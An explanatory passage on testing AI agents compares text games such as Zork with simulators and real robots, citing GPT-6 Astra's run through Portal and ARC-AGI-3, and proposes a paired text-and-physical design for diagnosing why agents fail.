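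The technology site tbreak reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, completed Portal, a 3D game of spatial puzzles, using screenshots and the player's coordinates. According to Notebookcheck, the game froze whenever the model was choosing its next action, and the run took about 24 hours and 3,300 tool calls. Freezing the game removes time pressure, which is also absent from text games such as Zork, where players can take as long as they like over each move. The BEHAVIOR contest, by contrast, requires a robot's software to respond at least once per second.

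Models may translate what they encounter into symbols even when no server does it for them. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 into logical rules and a private shorthand. Those games have clear rules and discrete turns, so they are much easier to put into symbols than a physical object such as a wet jar lid.

### Choosing a test

Text games are better than embodied benchmarks for testing whether an agent explores sensibly, remembers what it has found, or revises a wrong idea. Researchers can run thousands of games, hide one fact at a time, or rename every object, and they don't have to wonder whether the agent saw the object. A simulated kitchen would mostly add expense to a test of whether the agent looks for an apple in the fridge before the drawer.

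A simulator is necessary when the result depends on the layout of a space or on what the agent can see, such as whether it finds an apple behind a milk carton. If it includes the relevant physics, it can also reveal plans that succeed in a text game but would fail in a physical space. ALFRED could show that a pot is too big for a microwave, but not that it is slippery. There is no good substitute for a real robot when testing grip, friction and worn-out sensors, or when deciding whether a robot is ready for somebody's home.

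If the aim is to explain a failure, a paired design can do more than either test alone. The same agent attempts the same task in text and in a physical version:

| In text | In the physical version | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The plan works, and the agent sees and moves well enough to carry it out |
| Succeeds | Fails | The agent misperceived something, moved badly or met a constraint that the text omits |
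| Fails | Succeeds | The parser rejected a reasonable command, or the images showed something the text left out |
| Fails | Fails | Its plan or knowledge is probably at fault, though the two failures may have different causes |

The second row still has three possible explanations. A third condition, which gives the agent perfect perception and movement in the physical version, helps to separate them. If the agent still fails, the text probably omitted something that matters. If it succeeds, the problem was perception or movement, and supplying only one of them would show which.

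Researchers can pair a simulator with a real robot for the same reason, as *LLM4Robot-Bench* does for handling objects. If a task works only in the simulator, the simulation probably left something out.
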